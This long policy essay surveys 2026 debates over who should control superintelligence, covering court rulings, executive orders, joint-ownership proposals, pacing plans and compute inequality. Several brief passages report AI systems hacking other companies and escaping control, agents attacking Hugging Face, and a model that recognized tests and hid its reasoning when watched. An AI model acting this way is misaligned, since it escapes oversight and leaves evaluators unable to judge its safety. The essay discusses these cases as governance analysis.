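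Two federal courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company it portrayed as a saboteur, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for saying so, because a second designation, under a different law, was still in force.

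On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation by two votes to one. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found no evidence of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

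Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the ban covers work for the Pentagon but not the rest of the government.

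The ruling weakens one of the protections against a coup. A developer that trained its AI to refuse to help a president seize power would also be imposing a restriction that the customer might dislike. The Pentagon could answer that a coup isn't a lawful use, but someone has to judge whether an order is lawful when it is given, and if the model may not, the official who gave the order decides. According to Chatham House, the administration went further on June 5 and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

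### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. He had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review period had reportedly shrunk from 90 days to 30.

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licensing scheme.

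The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but thought it created significant machinery, including classified benchmarks. It is understandable to classify tests of hacking skill, since the questions could help attackers. But the public then can't see where the threshold is or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

Ten days later the government did something much closer to licensing when it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). After the government withdrew the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers don't normally use "alignment" to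 mean agreement with one country's government.

Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and, as far as anyone has reported, did not need to issue an order. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best products overnight, so it had good reason to agree, whatever it thought of the request.

### The Accord and the bills before Congress

The administration turned to written commitments on September 29, when Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for all AI, so the Accord isn't limited to systems that exceed human ability. On December 3 Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum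 standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

Outside auditors could be an improvement, because until now companies have mostly decided what to show outsiders. But the companies have to hire the auditors before the minimum standards are ready, and the commitments are voluntary. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract also has a reason to be lenient.

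Only Congress can give officials a lasting power to block a dangerous model and also set limits on that power. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals on December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | Main features |
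|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

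None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with models that a company keeps for its own use, because evaluators inside the company could see them before any release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Altman is right that early superintelligence is only a couple of years away, it might arrive at about the time those measures take effect. None of the three would have the state own a company or build the AI itself.

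### Competence, legitimacy and everyone else

The events of 2026 show that a state can act quickly. Within hours of Amazon's warning about the jailbreak, officials had stopped the spread of a model they considered dangerous, which no competitor or customer could have done. But they targeted the restriction poorly. Barring foreigners did little to stop dangerous American users, and it took the model away from people who defend computer networks in allied countries. Government departments also seemed to disagree about Anthropic. While the Pentagon called the company a security risk, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against adversaries, according to Chatham House.

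Much of this looks like improvisation by a government that had no suitable law and few standing procedures. It is evidence about one administration in one year, and a permanent regulator with its own experts might do better. But running Aschenbrenner's project would take much more competence than deciding whether to allow a release. He expects the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, so it would need that competence soon.

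The argument from legitimacy also looks weaker after this year. Trump won an election, which gives his administration a claim to decide that no company has. But voters and legislators had little part in the decisions, which were made through a social media post, an unexplained letter and a private request. Aschenbrenner puts a lot of trust in American checks and balances, which have lasted over 200 years. They worked in the Pentagon case to the extent that independent judges examined the government's reasons and one ruled against it. But the courts gave conflicting preliminary rulings in the spring, and the first final ruling took nearly six months. If AI were improving itself quickly, that could be long enough for the side with the stronger system to make the ruling irrelevant.

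Other countries had the least say. When Mythos 5 first came back, every approved user was American. The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which Chatham House expects to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access. Its experts also doubt that restrictions can fully stop the technology from spreading, and note that some countries already prefer Chinese open-source models. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade barriers, classes the June directive as "certainly harmful".

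Better procedures in Washington would help Americans more than anyone else. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections. If the US government alone controlled superintelligence, those people would depend on its goodwill, however fairly it treated its own citizens. A Chinese state project would leave even more people in that position, because people in China couldn't vote their government out either.

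## The cases for shared control and for building no superintelligence yet

People outside the United States would have more say if several countries built superintelligence together, or if anyone in the world could buy voting shares in the company that built it. Researchers have worked out both ideas in some detail. Others think it's too early to argue about who should hold superintelligence, because nobody could control it.

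### A joint project on the Intelsat model

A group of countries jointly owned the main international satellite network through an organization called Intelsat from 1964 until it was privatized in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States could have built the network alone. It took on partners largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed some cooperation, since other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

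Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. They voted in proportion to their expected use. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above 50%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. In practice most decisions were unanimous. The satellites reached every continent by 1969, in time for the moon landing, and a rival Soviet system stayed small. A second agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%.

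The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, roughly on these terms:

- There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that are essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.
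- Members would share the profits. Other countries would receive some equity and cheap, restricted access to the AI if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries that refused.
- Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to the leaders of every founding member. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

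A major decision would need the support of six of the nine founders, so any four could block it. The United States could block one by itself, because everyone else would have only 48% of the votes. The allies could therefore stop some American plans but couldn't make the United States do anything it didn't want to. India, with over a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the equity unless it bought more. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but he doubts that anything much fairer is feasible.

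The protection is weakest if the American government defects, which is the case that matters most. That government could send troops into the data centers on its own territory, and American engineers would know how to train a replacement model. A kill switch helps only if whoever holds the building can't disable it first. The safeguards are still worth having because they would probably delay a seizure and make it obvious to everyone, even if they couldn't prevent it.

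MacAskill's draft treaty also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate later, in this case up to five years after AGI arrives. By then the project might have built superintelligence, and a country that had seized it would have little reason to negotiate. The allies' bargaining power is greatest before the project starts, while the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and foreign researchers.

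### Shares for anyone who can buy them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a new international organization in time, so he would rather use an institution that already works. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more AI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products. It would also promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

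Shareholders and the host government would thus share control. Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Profits would go to shareholders, and to the public through taxes.

The member most likely to defect is the host government, which might be tempted to take over the company once it became enormously valuable. The main protection Bostrom proposes is that rich and influential people, including many in the host country, would lose money in a takeover. The company could also spread its data centers across several countries and give each of a group of governments a cryptographic key. Its computers would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. With nine keyholders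 and a minimum of four messages, for example, six governments would have to stop sending messages to shut the company down.

Bostrom argues that this is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude everyone outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people own all of something in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

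So Bostrom's plan does better in the comparison, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. A poor American would be worse off under his plan, because an equal stake in a national project is worth more than the few shares that person could afford. Bostrom asks what poor people in other countries would realistically get otherwise, and the answer may well be nothing. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf.

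Anthropic's share sale in November was a small step towards this model, although the company's trust, rather than its shareholders, can choose most of the board. Owning shares wouldn't have protected foreigners' access to Fable 5 when the Commerce Department cut it off. Bostrom expects the host government to restrict sales of the strongest AI, perhaps even to its own citizens, and accepts that rivals such as China would probably continue their own projects. He also intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It could spread the profits and give foreigners some votes, but the host government would still have most of the power to decide who uses the technology.

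### Apertus and the Manchester Compact

Governments can also build AI and give it away. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are open. Publicly funded researchers decide how to build it, and anyone may use it. Even if Switzerland stopped paying for new versions, it couldn't take back the copies people already have.

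A country that runs Apertus doesn't depend on a foreign supplier, but the model couldn't compete with a superintelligence. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, while the model Meta published in October has 816 billion. Closing the gap would be expensive. If current trends continue, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about as much as Switzerland's economy produces in a year. A large group of countries could perhaps afford it, but they would have to agree on who was in charge, as Intelsat's members did.

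The British government has suggested shared rules instead of a shared system. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 30, 2026) that Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

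The G20 includes China and India, unlike MacAskill's founding group. But each country would keep whatever AI it had, so people elsewhere would benefit only from the added safety. The G20 also works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so a government that broke the compact might suffer little more than embarrassment. The compact could still be a useful first step, because inspectors need an agreed definition of human control before they can check whether anyone has lost it.

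### The case that nobody can control it yet

All of these designs assume that the people in charge could direct the system. The Future of Life Institute's "Statement on Superintelligence", published in October 2025, starts from the possibility that they couldn't. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

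This proposal would give the public a kind of veto, even over a superintelligence that scientists thought was safe. But the statement is very short and doesn't specify who would measure the consensus, how the public would give its consent or who would enforce the ban. Its signatories probably disagree about all three, and omitting these details may be what allowed so many different people to sign.

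Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made the same case against Zuckerberg in August. He noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something far smarter (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer developers toward controllable tools, which he thinks could still bring scientific breakthroughs.

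If Aguirre is right, neither broad access nor a joint project run by nine democracies is safer than exclusive control. The hacks are good evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their current models. They don't show that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, but Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on that. A developer who wants to build something much more capable should have to explain why it would be easier to control than systems that have already escaped.

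It is harder to say which systems still count as tools. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre drew the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Many of the agents people use at work in late 2026 have a good deal of all three, so a regulator who applied this test strictly might have to restrict existing products.

Another reason to wait comes from Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse or an ant. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks that whoever steered such a system would probably have a decisive advantage. Bourgon would like humanity to build one eventually, if people could direct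 it to good ends.

As researchers learn to make AI obedient, Aguirre's worry about losing control becomes a weaker reason to wait. But the worry about who gives the orders grows, because an obedient superintelligence would be much more useful to a would-be dictator than an unreliable one. Someone who takes both worries seriously would want better institutions as well as better science before anyone builds superintelligence.

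### Pacing: the letter and the six-week delay

Many people inside the AI companies want something milder than a ban. The July statement that Dawn Song of Meta signed was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now.

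Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are uncertain how serious the risk is but support that request. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they argue that preparing for a slowdown has little downside if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, while an actual slowdown could delay new medicines and other large benefits.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up AI research and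 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

He still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He knows the harm delay can do because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

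Instead, Amodei proposed legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The legislation would also let regulators block training and internal use, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, whereas Amodei's June proposal let the government block only releases.

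Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve security and alignment and is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. It paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using each one for research on more capable AI.

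Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks because its rivals are so close behind. But in December the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay does little when its competitors carry on and its own researchers continue their smaller experiments.

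The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 85 was a more accurate figure than 50, and that the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so waiting 14 days each time would add only 12 weeks.

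Häggström is right about the numbers, though Amodei called the waiting period a small first step and an experiment. Its main value may be to test whether a company can follow such a rule at all. The security work matters more directly, because a slowdown achieves little if somebody steals the weights. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

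On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman added that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

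Such a limit needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki had suggested log-perplexity a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. The second column below converts OpenAI's figures into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

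| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind nobody can yet predict |

This measure doesn't depend on guessing which abilities will become dangerous. It also accounts for better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. But Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between companies, which use different data, and that it misses improvements made after pretraining.

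OpenAI's own figures show how serious that second problem is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The models became far more capable in that time, mostly because of reasoning and other later-stage training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

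Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar criticism on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. Both companies seem to accept that perplexity can be at most one of several measures.

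OpenAI also left out most of the rules that would make a limit binding. Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would settle these questions by law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between the companies. If society should decide how smart AI may become, as Altman says, Amodei's approach is more suitable.

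### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

For verification, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent outsiders who would work inside the companies with offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Banking regulators sometimes work this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received the full access of an employee because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Governments would be far more reluctant to let a rival country's inspectors work inside their AI companies.

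Inspectors could check hardware instead. Frontier training needs very large data centers, which are hard to hide, and only a few factories make the chips. Countries could track those chips, forbid training above a certain amount of compute and inspect the largest sites. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 calculations per model. The method becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If self-improving AI made computers 100 times as productive, as Zuckerberg thinks possible, a secret site could do the work of an open one 100 times its size. Hardware checks would probably work for some years, but not indefinitely unless countries also limited efficiency research.

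Verifying that a model is safe enough for its developer to continue would be harder still. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. Amodei and Altman both want developers to demonstrate safety before they go further. If nobody can do that yet, a strict regulator would have to keep refusing permission, and the pacing they support would in practice become the pause that Amodei rejects.

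### Would rival states join?

The first official reactions were discouraging. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. The complaint has some merit, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict its access to chips. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that he insists a slowdown must not let China get ahead.

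One reply is that the United States could slow down a little without China's agreement. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a delay of a few weeks carries little risk, but one of a year or two could use up the whole lead. China would have to take part in a delay that long. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that both countries pause frontier development for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale, but noted that existing AI could support years of economic growth during the pause.

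Governments may also change their minds if they come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. A leader who expects to lose control of the system gains nothing by building it first. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and China's top diplomat has said that Beijing is speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organization. These steps give negotiators a starting point, though neither is an agreement to slow down.

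Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant country. If Amodei would, his disagreement with Aguirre is mainly about diplomacy, and a credible treaty could end it. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, which a treaty wouldn't settle.

### The power of the enforcers

Somebody would have to enforce a ban or a speed limit, and an agency that could enter and switch off any large data center would be very powerful. Boaz Barak's warning about emergency powers applies to such an agency. Its officials might harass a disfavored company, or ignore a secret military project at home while inspecting everyone else's.

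The best reply is that an agency with only the power to stop AI gains no AI of its own. The same argument can be used to defend Vitalik Buterin's plan for weekly signatures. Several governments could share the authority, as they would under that plan. MacAskill's joint project is more dangerous in this respect, because the same organization would run the strongest AI and forbid everyone else to build a rival. He lists the concentration of power among his main doubts about the project.

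A lasting limit on frontier AI would also change who has access to AI below the limit. Today's leading companies would lose their advantage because they would have to stop at the limit while others caught up. Open-weight models, which have been about six months behind, might reach it within a year or so if the limit allowed them to be published. Access to AI at that level would then be broad, so the governments setting the limit would have to decide whether that level was safe for everyone to have, as well as whether a few careful companies could control it.

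## Whether access to an AI service gives people power

On the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a reply that accepted its goal but rejected most of its plan. Goertzel has argued for decades for the kind of widely distributed AI that Zuckerberg now promises. According to Shimabukuro (2026), his main objection is that balancing power among a system's users does not distribute control of the system itself. Goertzel called the arrangement "home ownership in a company town" because Meta would hold the power if every personal superintelligence ran on its infrastructure under its licenses, even though people would have access.

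People in a company town could own their houses and be equal to one another while all depending on the same firm for work, groceries and water. Zuckerberg's safety argument requires more than this kind of equality, because he wants people to be able to check powerful institutions, which include Meta.

Goertzel's contrast is slightly overstated. A person who uses an AI to win a dispute with a bank has gained some power, even if someone else owns the computers. How much power they gain depends on whether the provider can take the AI away or influence what it does, and on how much more AI the bank can afford.

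### What the provider can still do

A provider can replace the model. In August 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without warning. Many of them protested, and within days the company brought the old model back, but only for paying subscribers.

The provider can also raise the price, and people who have built a business around an agent will find it hard to refuse. It can also end the service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June when Fable 5 went offline. The media researcher Brandtzaeg (2026) adds in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that the companies decide which models exist and which kinds of personalization to allow.

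Influence over an agent's advice is harder to notice. A commentary in Tech Policy Press warns that advertisers could pay to have a free assistant steer users toward their products. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention advertising, but the consultant Daly notes in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Meta's annual report attributes "substantially all" of the company's revenue to ads.

The private mode that Zuckerberg promises wouldn't stop Meta from training the model to prefer some products, and users might keep trusting a model trained this way. If it recommended one brand of mattress 55% of the time instead of 50%, no single user could detect the bias. Somebody would have to compare thousands of answers, which is easier for a regulator or a rival company than for the person buying the mattress.

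Users could have more power if they had a say in the company's decisions, and Facebook once tried this. From 2009 to 2012 it let users vote on some changes to its policies, but a result was binding only if 30% of all users took part. In the last vote, most of the about 670,000 voters opposed changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so the result wasn't binding. Another piece in Tech Policy Press argues that the system was never a meaningful check on the company. Zuckerberg's essay proposes nothing similar for AI.

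### The superintelligent lawyer on two budgets

Zuckerberg's lawyer example assumes that both sides have equally good AI. Suppose instead that a landlord and a tenant use the same model in an eviction case, but the landlord can pay for a hundred times as much compute. An agent can use extra compute to improve its work by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. So the landlord's agent might make 1,000 attempts to find a winning argument while the tenant's makes 10.

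How much this matters depends on how hard the argument is to find. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows the results for these budgets, and then the results if compute becomes ten times cheaper for both sides.

| Chance of success per attempt | Tenant, 10 attempts | Landlord, 1,000 attempts | Tenant, 100 attempts | Landlord, 10,000 attempts |
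|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | nearly 100% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 63% |

The landlord's extra compute barely helps if the argument is easy to find, such as a well-known rule about notice periods, but it is decisive if the AI finds the argument only once in a hundred attempts. When compute becomes cheaper, the tenant starts to catch up on that argument, but the landlord gains a large lead on even harder ones. Cheaper AI for everyone therefore doesn't make the two sides equal unless the case runs out of harder arguments, as many ordinary cases probably would. The landlord's advantage is somewhat smaller than calculated here, because repeated attempts by the same model tend to miss the same things.

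Courts can also limit the advantage of extra compute. If the tenant has a receipt for the rent, more reasoning by the other side can't remove that evidence. Judges set page limits, and in US federal courts each side may normally ask the other only 25 written questions and take only ten depositions (interviews under oath).

Where such limits are loose, the side with more compute can win by filing more than the other side can handle. Daly expects AI lawyers to produce endless motions and demands for documents, which he calls "automated attrition instead of justice". The tenant's agent could read everything the landlord's agent wrote only if the tenant could pay for the compute. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analyst's critique, points out that giving both sides the same software wouldn't equalize their money, time or tolerance for risk. A tenant who might lose their home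 may have to settle with a landlord who could lose the case and still appeal.

Still, Zuckerberg is making a comparison with courts as they are now. In many American eviction and debt cases, only one side has a lawyer. In ten attempts, the tenant's agent would find most of the easy arguments, and those might be worth more than everything the landlord's agent found in the next 990. So he is probably right about small disputes. His claim is weaker for patent cases and lawsuits against large companies, where there is plenty to search through and a rare argument can be worth millions.

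A court could remove much of the difference by giving both sides the same compute budget. Amodei proposes a right to AI as capable as the government's, which would have a similar effect when the state is the opponent. Zuckerberg proposes no such rule, and his plan for distributing compute would have the opposite effect.

### A free tier and an auction

In its essay, Meta predicts that auctioning extra compute on top of a free service will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

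An auction gives AI access to whoever will pay the most, who may not be the person who cares most about getting it. A tenant may care far more about a case than their landlord does but be able to bid only $100 against the landlord's $10,000. Serious Insights gives the example of a wealthy company that outbids a rare-disease researcher to train an advertising system. An employer could likewise outbid its workers, which is part of the prediction in the intelligence curse argument.

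Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg counts on extra compute to keep the police ahead of criminals. If extra compute is enough for that, it should also help the landlord against the tenant. He could answer that a judge protects the tenant, but then safety depends partly on the court and its rules, as well as on giving everyone an AI.

Zuckerberg's rule that people should direct most of the world's intelligence wouldn't prevent this kind of inequality. Suppose a billion people each get one unit of compute for free, and another ten million each buy 100 units. Every unit would serve some individual's goals, as he wants, but the buyers, about 1% of the users, would have half of the compute.

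Daly thinks the plan faces a dilemma. If intelligence stays scarce enough to auction, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there will be nothing left to auction. Abundance would be good for users, but even an auction would have advantages. The highest bidders' money could pay for the free tier. Meta would also need some way to ration scarce compute, and the alternatives are long queues or letting Meta choose which requests deserve more. Letting Meta choose would give it even more power than an auction would.

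So the size of the free allowance matters more than the auction. An allowance that covered the easy and moderately hard arguments in the table would protect most tenants. Zuckerberg promises "sufficient compute for all people to use it" but doesn't say how much that is, or what would stop Meta from reducing it once people depended on it.

### Who has gained from equal access so far

People who get the same AI don't all benefit equally from it. Schools are a good place to see this because they can give a whole class the same tool and test everyone afterwards. Zuckerberg also uses education as an example, promising everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject".

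*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs on shared tablets or computers.

Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests.

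Stronger students benefited more, with the gain rising by about 0.2 for each standard deviation by which a student started ahead. Taken literally, this means a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below gained about 0.06. The LearnLM Team notes that new educational technology often widens such gaps, and suspects that low motivation and literacy hold weaker students back.

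The second trial had less impressive results. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended extra lessons. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practicing mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during those lessons. The other grades had the usual extra lessons, often with software that had no conversational AI.

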